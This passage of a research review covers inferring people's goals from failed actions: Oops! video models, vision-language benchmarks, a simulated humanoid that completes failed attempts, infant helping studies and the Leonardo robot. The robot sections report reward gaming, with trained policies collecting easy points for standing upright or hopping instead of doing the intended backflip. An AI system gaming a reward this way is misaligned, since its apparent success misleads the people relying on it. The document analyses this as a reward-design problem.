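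3. Penalise any change that makes the sequence look less coherent than it was.
4. Repeat until the network classes every clip as intentional, or for at most 25 steps.
5. Run the adjusted clips through the transformer and use the linear layer to read off a subject, verb and object.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to reducing this quantity:

J = max(0, order loss after the change − order loss before it) + 2 × failure loss

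The order loss is high when the sequence looks scrambled, and the failure loss is high when the clips look unintentional. Each step changes each number by 0.03, so no number can change by more than 0.75 in total.

Researchers use the same technique to fool image classifiers with tiny changes to a picture. Epstein and Vondrick acknowledge the connection and argue that the technique is useful here, because the change that fools the network should turn a failed action into the successful one.

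The smallest change that makes a failed ending look intentional may not show what the person intended. Suppose a video shows someone lifting a loop towards a prong and dropping it on the table. The changed ending might show the loop on the prong, or it might show the person deliberately setting it down on the table. The coherence penalty favours endings that fit the beginning, but setting the loop down fits well enough. The procedure uses the failure mainly as an example to avoid, so any information about the goal has to come from what the person did before it.

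To evaluate auto-correct, Epstein and Vondrick compared the linear layer's guesses before and after the change. After correction, the workers' description of the goal appeared among the top five guesses 1.6 percentage points more often, and their description of what went wrong appeared 3.3 points less often. Correction with the Kinetics features raised the goal description's rate by only 0.4 points, and simply extending the person's path from before the failure raised it by 0.6 points.

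The correct goal also rose by 15.8 million places in the ranking of possible answers, a small rise given that a vocabulary of 3,615 words allows up to 47 billion combinations. These improvements were larger than for the alternatives, but a gain of 1.6 points means that auto-correct seldom brought the right goal into the top five.

### Vision-language models on the same videos

Roboticists have since used these videos to train a humanoid robot, and other researchers have used them to test vision-language models, which respond in text to prompts that combine text with images or video. Early results from these tests were poor. *Navigating Hallucinations for Reasoning of Unintentional Activities* (2024) reports that models asked why an action had become unintentional often invented details and, even when they detected the change, often gave very generic reasons for it.

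In *Black Swan*, Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues (2025) cut 1,655 of the Oops! test videos into a beginning, an unexpected event and an aftermath. For some questions, the model saw only the beginning and the aftermath and had to work out what happened in between. For others, it saw the whole video. The table shows the best model's score on each kind of question and a person's score on 150 questions of that kind.

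| Question | Best model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what happened in the hidden middle | 65.1% (GPT-4o) | 90.0% |
| Judge a guess about the hidden middle | 63.2% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 85.3% |
| Choose the best description of the whole video | 79.3% (GPT-4o) | 95.3% |
| Judge a guess after seeing the whole video | 60.1% (GPT-4o) | 92.0% |

Part of the difficulty was recognising what the video showed. When Chinchure and colleagues gave the model LLaVA-Video human-written captions of the beginning and aftermath, its score on a sample of questions about the hidden middle rose from 58.6% to 65.0%. Some of GPT-4o's errors came from an assumption that things had worked normally. When a garbage truck malfunctioned in one video, the model answered as if the truck had picked up the garbage. Robots make similar errors when they learn from demonstrations that are assumed to have succeeded.

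GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. *The 1st BlackSwan Challenge* (2026), a competition on the same videos, still quoted the gap of up to 32 points in its February 2026 call for entries. The questions also concern what happened, so a model could describe a spill perfectly without knowing where the person had meant to take the groceries.

Models have improved more at finding the moment of failure. In *SPIKE-RL*, Ravi, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model write several predictions of what would happen next, then estimate the probability of each before and after seeing the next frame. A large shift in these probabilities counts as surprise, and the system places the failure where surprise peaks. It came within a quarter of a second of the marked moment on 62.9% of clips, about the same as the 62.1% that Epstein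 and colleagues reported for people. The underlying model scored only 6.6% when asked directly which frames were surprising.

Within one second, however, the system scored 69.1% and people 88.0%. Of the answers that missed by more than a quarter of a second, about two thirds of people's were still within one second, compared with only about a sixth of the system's. The Kinetics network from 2020 scored higher on the one-second measure, at 75.9%, though possibly on a different selection of test clips. Ravi and colleagues also trained their system partly on Oops! videos.

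Surprise also differs from failure. A bird swooping in surprises a viewer regardless of what the person below was trying to do, and a skateboarder's tenth fall on the same trick is still a failed attempt, though it may surprise nobody.

### Newer tests of related abilities

More recent tests cover parts of the problem. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (2026) asked six frontier models to warn of danger in road videos. All six were less reliable than the average person, given the same frames, at distinguishing the start of a hazard from the moments leading up to it. *What's the Catch?* (2026) asked people and models to detect frames in the wrong order, a task similar to Epstein and Vondrick's second training signal. People succeeded in 75.0% to 91.7% of cases, depending on the dataset, and no model exceeded 70%.

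A miss can also last only a fraction of a second. *Moment-Video* (2026) reports that 34 models had difficulty with questions that depend on a brief event. More frames helped some models, but errors remained even when a human reviewer judged that the frames were enough to answer the question.

Several tests use robots' failures instead of people's. *FailSafe* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were reasonably good at detecting that a simulated robot had failed, but identified the type of failure less than 20% of the time. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 systems on 2,197 robot attempts. The best system had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, a measure that averages the scores on successes and failures so that guessing earns 0.5. Systems did very well when they could see an object move to where it should go, but were close to guessing when success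 depended on whether two things touched. Distinguishing a loop hanging on a prong from one resting against it could pose the same problem.

An observer who recognises that an attempt failed must still infer the goal, which the scene may only imply. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) analyses the errors of 24 models on visual puzzles and attributes 57% of the video errors to missing or misreading something the scene only implied. Another model, Claude Opus 5, assigned the causes, so the exact share is uncertain.

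*IntentVLM* (2026) describes a system that does try to name goals. Like the systems in which a language model suggests goals, it proposes several that could explain a video and selects the most probable, so it must also allow for mistakes when an attempt fails.

None of these tests compares current models with people at naming what someone in a failed attempt wanted. Such a test could use Epstein and Vondrick's annotations, which include workers' descriptions of the goal for 3,404 test videos. A model and a new group of people could watch each video and name the goal, earning points for the intended result but not for describing the accident. The test should favour videos whose beginnings fit more than one goal, because otherwise a model could name the right goal without using the failure.

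## A humanoid robot that completes what a person in a video failed to do

Meltzoff's toddlers had to work out what the adult wanted and then do it themselves. Idrees and Choi attempt both steps with a simulated humanoid robot. A vision-language model infers from one video what a person was trying to do, and the robot, which is never shown a successful attempt, practises until it can do it.

The six videos come from the Oops! dataset and show people trying and failing to walk along a log, kick a football into a goal, kick a target, jump onto a box, do a handstand and do a backflip. Idrees and Choi picked clips with some usable movement and a goal the robot could achieve in simulation. The robot learns a separate policy for each clip.

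The robot imitates the person until the point of no return, Idrees and Choi's term for the last moment when the person's movement still helps complete the task. It then pursues the inferred goal.

### From the video to a training routine

The procedure has six steps:

1. Software estimates the person's movement in three dimensions from the single-camera video. The researchers fit this movement to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and line it up with a simulated scene.
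2. GPT-5 receives frames from the video. It names the intended outcome, writes three candidate rewards, and estimates a window of time that should contain the point of no return.
3. The robot learns to track the person's movement. At first, each practice run starts at a random moment in the movement, so the robot can practise later parts before it is able to reach them. After that, every run starts at the beginning, because errors can build up over a full run.
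4. The robot trains briefly with each candidate reward, and the researchers keep the one that leads to the most successes.
5. The robot trains for longer with that reward, while the reward for tracking fades out partway through each run.
6. The researchers test the robot with tracking ending at different times. The latest time that gives the best success rate is the measured point of no return.

The tracking reward is a weighted average of four scores, which compare the robot with the person on joint angles, joint speeds, the positions of the hands and feet, and the movement of the body as a whole. Each score is exp(−k × e), where e is the error and k sets how strict the comparison is. The score is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows.

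Each task reward GPT-5 writes is a sum of points for different parts of the task. The one Idrees and Choi kept for football gives up to 0.12 for bringing a foot near the ball, 0.30 for touching it, 0.22 for the ball's speed towards the goal and 0.18 for its closeness to the goal. Staying upright and not falling add another 0.18 in total, and hovering without contact subtracts 0.10.

### Fading out the person's movement

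In the fifth step, the robot's reward at time t is

r(t) = r_task + λ(t) × r_track

The task reward, r_task, applies throughout the run. The tracking weight, λ, stays at 0.5 for the first 90% of the time before the release, the moment when tracking ends. It then falls steadily to zero and remains there.

Suppose the release comes two seconds into a run, and the robot scores 0.3 on the task and 0.8 on tracking throughout. For the first 1.8 seconds, λ is 0.5 and the total reward is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. At 1.9 seconds, λ has fallen to 0.25 and the total reward to 0.5. From two seconds onwards, λ is 0, so the robot receives only the 0.3 for the task and gains nothing by copying the person's fall.

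The release time varies at random between runs, within the window that GPT-5 estimated. Idrees and Choi asked for a window because it is hard to tell from a video exactly when a movement starts to go wrong. Varying the release time also makes the robot finish the task from a range of positions. The robot receives the release time as an input, so it can prepare for the change. After the release, the inputs that describe the person's movement are all zero.

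The same neural network controls the robot before and after the release. Idrees and Choi compared this with using one network for tracking and another for completing the task, and measured jerk, which is how abruptly the joints' acceleration changes. On the log, the only task they used for this comparison, jerk rose from about 0.17 to 0.90 when the second network took over, but only from 0.30 to 0.42 with a single network. The comparison doesn't measure how often the robot succeeded.

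### The goal alone was not enough

The table shows how often the robot succeeded with the full method and how often it succeeded when it trained on the task reward without the person's movement.

| Task | What counted as success | Movement and task reward | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log walk | Moves at least 1 m along the log without falling | 100% | 0% |
| Football | Ball enters the goal area, and the robot stays upright and steady for 2 s | 100% | 0% |
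| Kick | Foot hits the target at 2 m/s or faster, and the robot stays upright and steady for 2 s | 99.3% | 0% |
| Box jump | Both feet on top of the box, upright and steady for 2 s | 75.8% | 0% |
| Handstand | Both hands on the ground, feet at least 40 cm above the pelvis for 0.5 s | 56.3% | 0% |
| Backflip | Turns fully upside down, then lands on both feet, upright and steady for 2 s | 41.7% | 0% |

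The robots trained on the task reward alone had the same inferred goal, expressed as the same reward, but never achieved it. They rarely fell over, surviving 94.6% of the box-jump runs and every run of the other tasks.

A robot that stays on its feet without doing the task may have learned to collect small, safe rewards. *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping* (2024) reports that four-legged robots tend to learn to stand still, because they have to squat and push off hard before they can earn the reward for being high in the air. In the football task, a robot could earn up to 0.18 by staying upright without ever touching the ball. Idrees and Choi do not describe what their unsuccessful robots did, but learning to collect this reward would explain why they survived.

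In this setup, the robot needed the useful part of the failed movement as well as the inferred goal. A toddler who realises that the loop belongs on the prong can already pick things up and put them down, but the robot had no such skills, so it had to get a way of moving from the failed attempt too.

Learning from a goal alone can still work, at least in simulation. *DeepMimic* (2018), whose tracking reward Idrees and Choi adapted, also trained simulated characters without any movement to imitate. They hit a target with a kick in 55% of trials and with a ball in 93%. Their reward rose steadily as the foot or ball got closer to the target, which probably made learning easier. In the ball task, the character ran to the target with the ball instead of throwing it, so a robot given only a goal may also reach it in a way the person never intended.

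The comparison also seems to remove several kinds of help at once. The full method rewards the robot for tracking, trains it to track beforehand, and lets it practise from the middle of the movement. Any of these could have made the difference. In the quadruped work, some practice jumps started at a random height and upward speed, so that the robot experienced being in the air before it had learned to take off. A similar start might have helped the humanoid without using the person's movement.

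Idrees and Choi did not test the opposite case, a robot that tracks the movement without any task reward, which would have shown how much the inferred goal added. The box jump provides some indirect evidence that copying alone would not have been enough, because success fell sharply when tracking continued into the failed part of the video.

### A backflip without the flip

When tracking ended early in the backflip task, the robot rarely succeeded. It usually jumped backwards and landed on its feet without turning over, and it rarely fell.

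The reward explains why. Turning upside down was worth only 0.05 of a possible 1. The remaining 0.95 came from reaching the landing area, putting weight on both feet, standing at the right height, keeping still and staying upright. A robot that hopped into the landing area and stood there could therefore earn almost the full reward without attempting the much riskier flip.

The robot succeeded at the backflip more often once it tracked the person's failed movement long enough to be upside down. By then it had copied the flip and only had to land and steady itself, which it learned from the task reward.

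*DeepMimic* had a similar problem even though it rewarded its character for imitating a successful backflip. When every practice run started from the beginning of the movement, the character learned a small backwards hop. It still scored an average of 0.730, compared with 0.791 for a character that had practised from points throughout the flip. A character that has never been upside down can't learn that being upside down earns more reward, and a poor jump can make the landing worse. Giving the flip more weight in GPT-5's reward might therefore have helped less than one would expect.

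A system can thus name the right goal and still turn it into a poor reward. Someone who describes the goal as "do a backflip" doesn't need to say that turning over matters more than landing neatly, but a reward has to give each part a numerical weight. The robot's low success rate is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-5 understood what the person in the video wanted.

### When a failed movement stops being useful

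GPT-5 placed the start of the failure in the handstand video at about 2.5 to 2.8 seconds, but the robot succeeded most often when it kept tracking the person's movement until about 6.7 seconds. By then, this tracking had brought the robot upside down with its weight on its hands, so it only had to hold the position for half a second.

An attempt can look wrong and still take the robot closer to the goal. GPT-5 may have been right that the handstand had started to go wrong by 2.8 seconds, but someone who kicks up crookedly and wobbles has still got their feet into the air. A robot that can correct the wobble benefits from copying the kick.

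The late release also makes the result less impressive as an example of completing a failed act. By 6.7 seconds, the robot had copied nearly everything a handstand requires. Idrees and Choi do not say which release time produced the 56.3% in the table, so it is hard to tell how much of the handstand the robot had to do without the person's movement to copy.

The useful part of the movement varied between the other tasks:

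- In the kick, success stayed high after GPT-5's window had passed, because the robot had learned to recover from the beginning of a fall. It failed only when it tracked the person well into the fall.
- In football, success went up and down with the release time at first. It became reliable once the person's movement had brought the robot to the ball with its leg swinging.
- In the box jump, the robot did best when it copied the approach and the crouch before take-off, then finished the jump itself.

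Idrees and Choi conclude that GPT-5's window is useful for training but is not enough to determine where the point of no return lies. That point depends partly on what the robot can recover from, which the video doesn't show. A newer model might estimate the person's movement more accurately and still choose the wrong moment for this robot. They found the best moment only by testing the trained robot, which required them to know what success looked like.

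### Did GPT-5 infer the right goals?

Idrees and Choi did not separately measure whether GPT-5 had named the right goals. They report how often the robot met success criteria they wrote themselves, so the robot could not pass just by satisfying GPT-5's own idea of success. But the criteria probably also affected the training, because the researchers chose among GPT-5's three rewards by success rate. If one reward had aimed at the wrong goal, this step would probably have removed it.

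The simulated scenes also held clues to the intended goal, including a goal area for the ball, a landing area for the backflip and a patch of ground for the hands. The rewards referred to all three. Whoever set up these scenes needed some idea of what the person wanted to do. A robot that had to find the goal itself would need to work out which parts of the scene mattered.

GPT-5 may also have inferred the person's aim from the familiar activity, without using the failure. A person running towards a football in front of a goal probably wants to score, whether or not they miss. To test this, an experimenter could give one copy of the model only the frames from before the failure and another the whole video, then compare their answers.

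The robot may also meet the researchers' criteria for success without achieving what the person wanted. The log-walk reward encourages the robot to move towards the far end of the log, but the robot only has to travel one metre to succeed. If the person wanted to reach the other end, a score of 100% does not show that the robot can get there.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) shows how researchers can measure the inferred goal separately. In this system, a vision-language model writes short programs that describe what a person might have been trying to do with objects on a table. Planning software then estimates how sensible the person's actions would have been under each description. After one demonstration, people judged that the best description matched the real goal in three of four tasks. The system's plans for new scenes met the real goal 42%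 of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three.

Measuring inference separately from success was useful because versions of the system without the planning-based scoring never inferred the full goal, yet their plans occasionally met it by luck. A robot's success rate can therefore overstate its understanding. It can also understate that understanding when the robot infers the goal correctly but acts clumsily.

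However, Zandonati and colleagues designed their system for successful demonstrations, so it rejects any goal that the demonstration did not achieve. If it were shown an adult dropping a loop beside a prong three times, it would assign zero probability to his wanting to hang the loop up. Idrees and Choi could use the system's way of measuring goals in their experiment, but not its way of inferring them.

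### From simulation to a real robot

Idrees and Choi got all their results in simulation, where a robot can fall thousands of times without damage. They trained 4,096 copies of the robot in parallel. A real robot would also have to cope with sensor errors, uneven ground and differences between its motors and the simulated ones.

According to *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026), which trains humanoids to perform flips and other athletic movements, movement recovered from video can be physically impossible for a robot, and the video does not record the forces that the person's muscles produced. A robot that tries to follow such a movement exactly may stop improving. These errors may be less serious in Idrees and Choi's method, because the person's movement only has to be good enough to help the robot until the release.

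*ATLAS* (2026) reports that a real humanoid learned to pick up objects, carry a box and handle objects while using stairs, learning each task from one related human video and an instruction. On three tasks from a public benchmark, the system succeeded in 29, 28 and 30 of 30 attempts. The instruction states what to do, so the robot doesn't have to infer the goal. Nobody has yet shown that a real humanoid can do as well with only a video of someone failing.

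Idrees and Choi also point out that they used only one type of robot and no tasks that require skilful hands. Their humanoid may be able to finish a person's log walk, but they would need to extend the method for it to hang a loop on a prong.

### Other robots that infer what a person meant

A real robot arm has learned to play air hockey from people who sometimes missed the puck. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) had 20 people each control the arm with a joystick for two minutes. Their method assumes that each recorded action is the action the person meant to take plus some error. The robot is therefore trained on other actions within a chosen distance of the recorded one, as well as the recorded action itself, to find a simple, consistent policy that stays close to what people did. If several people move the paddle slightly differently in the same situation,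 the robot can learn a single movement that none of them made exactly.

Robots that learned this way hit the puck more often than robots using any of three other methods, including ordinary imitation. Sagheb and Losey trained and tested each method 50 times, using 10 to 160 seconds of demonstrations. Their evidence is stronger than Idrees and Choi's in that it comes from a physical robot and from people making real mistakes.

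But the robot corrects people's actions without having to discover an unseen goal. The recordings included successful hits as well as misses, and the method assumes that everyone was trying to do the same thing. If people had different goals, the robot would probably learn only one of them. If the chosen distance is zero, the robot imitates the recorded actions, and if it is too large, the robot learns a policy that is too simple for the task. As with the donut method, the robot could also learn a mistake that everyone makes.

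Other robots learn from their own failures. *Learning from Failure* reports that average success on seven real-world tasks rose from 40% to 81% when robots used human videos to correct their failures. The robots' designers already know what the robots were trying to do, so the robots do not have to infer a person's goal.

The simulated helper in *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to completing a person's failed act. It watches people in a house and has to notice from their behaviour, such as repeatedly failing at an action, that they have a goal they cannot reach, then complete the missing step. In other episodes, it has to help someone who is mistaken about where an object is. Unlike Idrees and Choi's robot, which learns from a finished video, the helper must also decide when to act as events unfold.

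The helper completed 14.36% of the tasks, compared with 3.80% for GPT-5.4 without the system Zhang and colleagues added. The helper stepped in at the right time in a little over a third of the episodes where someone needed help, and almost never interfered when nobody did. GPT-5.4 alone stepped in at the right time in 10.59% of the episodes where someone needed help, so much of its poor performance came from doing nothing. Zhang and colleagues do not report separate results for people who repeatedly fail at an action, so the helper may be better or worse at recognising those people's goals than its overall score suggests.

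## Toddlers and robots helping people who fail at a task

A toddler who hangs up the loop after watching the adult in Meltzoff's experiment drop it may be trying to help the adult or may simply enjoy doing it. The re-enactment procedure can't distinguish these motives, because the child has the loop either way. Helping requires acting to achieve the other person's goal. If a man drops a pen and strains to reach it, a child who works out that he wants it could help by giving it to him, or could pick it up and start drawing.

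Timing also matters more for a helper, who usually watches an attempt still in progress and can step in too early or too late. The most useful help may be something the person never tried. For example, a child standing next to a pen that a man is straining to reach can hand it to him instead of copying his reach.

### Ten problems for an adult

Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, put 24 infants aged 18 months in ten situations where a man they had just met seemed to have trouble. Each had a matching control in which much the same thing happened but the man didn't seem to need help. The table gives one example of each kind of problem.

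| Problem | What the man did | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Object out of reach | Dropped a marker by accident and could not reach it | Threw the marker on the floor on purpose |
| Obstacle | Tried to put magazines into a cabinet and bumped into its closed doors | Bumped into the doors while lifting the magazines onto the cabinet |
| Wrong result | Tried to put a book on a stack, but it slipped off | Put the book down beside the stack |
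| Wrong means | Dropped a spoon through a small hole in a box and tried to grasp it through the hole, unaware of a flap in the side | Threw the spoon into the box on purpose |

Each infant saw five of the situations as problems and the other five as controls, so each comparison was between two groups of 12 infants. When a problem arose, the man looked only at the object for ten seconds, then looked back and forth between the object and the infant for another ten. In the final ten seconds he also named the problem, for example by saying "My marker!". He never asked for help, and he gave no reward or praise.

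In six of the ten tasks, including at least one of each kind, infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man had a problem than in the control. They handed him things he had dropped, put the book on the stack, opened the cabinet and got the spoon out through the flap. They took an average of 5.2 seconds to help, and 84% of the helping came in the first ten seconds, before he had looked at them. The problem trials lasted longer than the 20-second control trials, but most of the helping came so early that the extra time can't explain much of the difference.

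The other four tasks showed no significant difference, though a modest one could easily have gone undetected with groups of 12. Warneken and Tomasello also report that 22 of the 24 infants helped at least once. That figure is weaker evidence of helping than the comparison with the controls, because it could include an infant who likes picking things up and would have fetched the marker even if the man had thrown it away.

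Emulation explains the book-stacking result better than the marker result. A book moving towards the top of a stack shows where books can go, so an infant might put it there without thinking about the man. But nothing in the marker task shows a marker going from the floor to a hand. The man's reaching could draw an infant's attention to the marker, which might lead the infant to pick it up, but that wouldn't explain why the infant gives it to him.

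The marker task is easier than Meltzoff's test in that the man is reaching for something in plain view. The spoon task is harder because the infant has to reach the man's goal by a route the man doesn't know about.

### Chimpanzees helped with reaching

Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three young human-raised chimpanzees. A familiar caretaker played the person failing at the task. In the five tasks that involved reaching, each chimpanzee had 13 chances to fetch something for her when she needed it and 13 when she didn't.

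| Chimpanzee | Fetched when she was reaching | Fetched in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Alex | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Alexandra | 10 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Annet | 9 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

The difference was significant for each animal. The animals were slower than the infants, taking 12.9 seconds on average, and more often held the object for a few seconds before giving it up. None helped reliably with obstacles, wrong results or wrong means, even in two extra tasks that made the problem more obvious and allowed more time.

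Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes it easy to see both the goal and how to help. This fits with the feeding-hole experiments, where the goal was also obvious. Training may account for part of the result, because the caretaker had previously rewarded these chimpanzees for handing over objects they were holding, though not for fetching objects from out of her reach.

A later study makes it less likely that the chimpanzees helped only because they knew the person. In *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees and young children*, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) found that semi-free-ranging chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did, whether or not they received a reward. Chimpanzees also used a newly learned skill to let an unrelated chimpanzee reach food.

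### Why toddlers help

Warneken and Tomasello call the infants' behaviour altruistic because the infants gained nothing from it. *Infants Help a Non-Human Agent* (Kenward and Gredebäck, 2013) discusses two possible motives. Infants might feel concern for the person, or seeing an unfulfilled goal might prompt them to pursue it themselves (goal contagion). Other researchers have suggested that young children sometimes just want to see a goal reached, whoever it belongs to.

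Two-year-olds show signs of physiological arousal when they see someone in need, and these signs decrease when the person gets help, even from someone else. This is some evidence that toddlers help out of concern for the person, and it suggests that they aren't helping to get credit. But a child who only wants the task finished should also relax once someone else finishes it, so the finding doesn't rule out that motive.

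Whatever their motive for helping, infants still have to work out what the person was trying to do, so the motive makes little difference to whether they understood the failed attempt.

### A ball that could not get past a barrier

Kenward and Gredebäck tested whether infants would help an object with no arms, legs or face they could map onto their own. They showed 60 infants of about 17 months a yellow ball with fabric eyes, which an experimenter moved with a magnet under the table. The ball travelled up and down beside a barrier, then knocked into it repeatedly. A larger pink ball sat on the far side, next to an empty yellow shape that looked like a place for the yellow ball.

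Half of the infants saw a barrier of three blocks with gaps too narrow for the ball. The others saw only the middle block, which the ball could have gone around. The ball moved in exactly the same way for both groups, which is close to the kind of control needed in the argument over Meltzoff's objects.

Twelve of the infants who saw the complete barrier (40%) moved the ball to the other side at least once in up to six trials, compared with seven of those who saw the single block (23%). This difference could easily arise by chance. The trial counts are better evidence, because infants moved the ball across in 15% of trials with the complete barrier and 5% with the single block, a narrowly significant difference (p = 0.039).

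The infants who lifted the ball over used a method the ball had not tried and could not have used. Infants in both groups almost never copied its knocking, doing so in about 6% of trials. Kenward and Gredebäck take the lack of copying as evidence against goal contagion. I find that argument weak, because an infant who had adopted the ball's goal would want the ball on the other side and have no need to knock it against a block.

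The control was imperfect because 64% of the 14 adults who watched videos of the two scenes thought the ball was trying to get past the single block, while all of them thought it was trying to get past the complete barrier. If infants saw the scenes the same way, some of the control group were also helping, and the real effect of seeing a blocked goal is larger than the measured one. The parents knew the study was about helping, which may have biased the results in the other direction. However, they held their infants only by the waist, and infants in the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they handled the ball.

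### Do infants prefer those who help?

Many experiments test infants who are too young to help. The infants watch a puppet fail at something, then see one character help it and another get in its way. If the infants reach for the helper afterwards, researchers usually conclude that they understood the puppet's goal and liked the character who helped the puppet reach it.

One experiment separated the puppet's final goal from the action it had attempted. Infants of 8 and 15 months saw a bear puppet try and fail to open one of two boxes. One of two rabbits then helped the bear open the box, and the bear grasped the toy inside. A pair of hands then swapped the toys between the boxes. One rabbit opened the box the bear had struggled with, and the other opened the box that now held the bear's toy.

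Twenty-one of the 24 older infants reached for the rabbit that had given access to the toy, while 20 of the 24 younger ones reached for the rabbit that had opened the original box. The younger infants seem to have thought the bear wanted the box open. When other 8-month-olds saw the bear take the toy directly from an open box, they looked longer at the rabbit that later gave access to the toy. So who infants see as helpful depends on which goal they infer, and at eight months they may mistake a step towards the goal, such as opening the box, for the goal.

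A much larger study casts doubt on the method, however. In the original experiment of this kind, published in 2007, infants preferred a character who pushed a struggling climber up a hill to one who pushed it down. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) reports an attempt by 37 laboratories to repeat it with infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. In the test with the climber, 49.34% chose the helper. In a comparison test with an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance or from the other.

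The laboratories tested 1,018 infants and included 567 in the analysis. If about half of those 567 saw the climber, the 95% confidence interval for choosing the helper is roughly 44% to 55%, which rules out a strong preference for the helper in this test at this age.

Smaller studies had already failed to reproduce infants' preference for helpers. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020), only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper, even though Hamlin, who led the original study, had given the researchers detailed advice. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) describes two failed attempts to replicate a box-opening experiment in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper.

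Researchers who defend the effect point to other scenarios. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) found in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* that 11-month-olds looked longer at a puppet that returned a lost ball than at one that took it away. They also cite a meta-analysis, which pools many studies, as showing an overall preference for helpful characters even with the failed replications included. A meta-analysis can overstate an effect if researchers publish their successes more readily than their failures, whereas Lucca and colleagues committed to their method in advance. Woo and colleagues also found that the preference became unreliable or disappeared if a character broke its pattern of behavior even once.

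The result with the climber makes studies of preferences poor evidence that infants under a year old can infer a goal from a failure. Young infants could still recognise the struggling climber's goal and have no preference between the other two characters. The result also doesn't count against toddlers' own helping, which researchers have measured in older children by what they do for someone. It is a reason for caution about the study with the bear and the rabbits, which had only 24 infants at each age in the reaching test. Chance is an unlikely explanation for that study's results, though, because the two age groups made clear choices in opposite directions.

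### A robot that keeps track of what a person has seen

The swapped toys in the rabbit experiment resemble a problem that engineers set for a robot called Leonardo, in which the person who needs help doesn't know about the swap. *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009) describes the scenario. A woman watches someone put cookies in box A and chips in box B, and then she leaves the room. The contents are swapped while she is away, and when she comes back she tries to open box A.

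Her attempt will fail even if she opens the lock perfectly, because a false belief has led her to the wrong box. A robot that looked only at what is in box A now would conclude that she wants chips. Leonardo arrives at cookies as follows:

1. Ten cameras track reflective markers on the people and objects. From these, the robot builds a record of where everything is.
2. It keeps a second record for the person. To do this, it converts the camera data to her point of view and leaves out anything outside a cone in front of her or hidden behind an obstacle. She was out of the room during the swap, so her record still has the cookies in box A.
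3. It matches her movement to one that it can make itself, such as reaching, and looks for a suitable object near her hand that she can see. Here, that is the lock on box A.
4. It works forward from this action through a set of tasks it already knows. Undoing the lock lets her open the box beside it, and opening the box lets her take what her record says is inside. The robot stops if the next step has more than one possible answer.
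5. It looks up the cookies in its own record, finds them in box B, and works backwards from there to something it can do for her.

The robot therefore uses her record to infer her goal and its own record to choose how to help. If it used her record for both, it would help her open the wrong box.

Leonardo isn't dexterous enough to pick up food and hand it over. Two small boxes near the person each contain one of the foods, and Leonardo can open one of them by pressing a remote control. If it doesn't have the remote control, it can point.

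### Leonardo and 20 people

Breazeal and colleagues gave the robot and 20 people aged 18 to 65 the same four tasks, the last of which had two parts. The people could hand over cookies and chips that were beside them, but they could not talk. An actor played the person who needed help, and the people and the robot had to work out from the actor's behaviour which food he or she wanted.

In the third task, the actor tried to open a third box, which held only a key. The actor wanted to use the key to open the box where the chips had been, but the chips had since been moved to a box whose key lay in plain view. In the fourth task, two actors tried to open the same box one after the other. The first had missed the swap and the second had seen it, so they wanted different foods. A helper who always gave the food originally in the box, or always gave the food in it now, would be wrong about one of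 the actors.

The table shows how many of the 20 people gave each kind of help. The rest did nothing or, in two cases, opened the box another way or showed the actor the code.

| Task | Gave the right food | Only gestured helpfully | Gave the wrong food | Leonardo without the remote control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No swap | 16 | 0 | 2 | Did nothing |
| 2. Actor missed the swap | 14 | 3 | 3 | Pointed to the right box |
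| 3. Actor missed the swap and was after a key | 13 | 7 | 0 | Pointed to the right key |
| 4a. First actor missed the swap | 14 | 3 | 0 | Pointed to the right box |
| 4b. Second actor saw the swap | 13 | 1 | 4 | Did nothing |

When Leonardo had the remote control, it always opened the box containing the right food. Without the remote control, the robot did nothing in tasks 1 and 4b because the actor was already at the right box.

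Breazeal and colleagues had expected people to do better than the robot and were surprised by how many mistakes people made. Several people said they had trouble remembering where the food was and who knew about it. Leonardo has no such trouble, so the comparison probably reflects differences in memory more than in insight into other people. The robot also had markers on everything that mattered and knew in advance how locks, keys, boxes and food fit together. Breazeal and colleagues report what it did in each task but don't give a success rate over repeated runs.

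The method assumes that a person's beliefs match what they have seen, so it would go wrong with someone who had seen the swap and forgotten it, or had heard about it from a friend. It also infers a single goal without assigning probabilities, and Breazeal and colleagues say that more complex settings would require several weighted hypotheses. The method does not allow for clumsiness either. If someone reached for one lock and their hand landed on another, Leonardo would probably take the second lock as the target. The method can interpret a failure caused by a false belief, but the slips and near misses of Meltzoff's adult could mislead it.

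### Finishing what a teacher could not see

Breazeal and colleagues also used the two records to help a simulated Leonardo learn from incomplete demonstrations. A teacher put pegs into the holes of several blocks, but a barrier hid a blue block from her, so its hole stayed empty. The robot learned to fill every hole when it took her view into account, but when the researchers switched this ability off, it learned to fill every hole except those in blue blocks.

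The empty hole is a little like an unfinished act, because the teacher would presumably have filled it if she had known it was there. A robot that copied her exactly would repeat her oversight every time it did the task.

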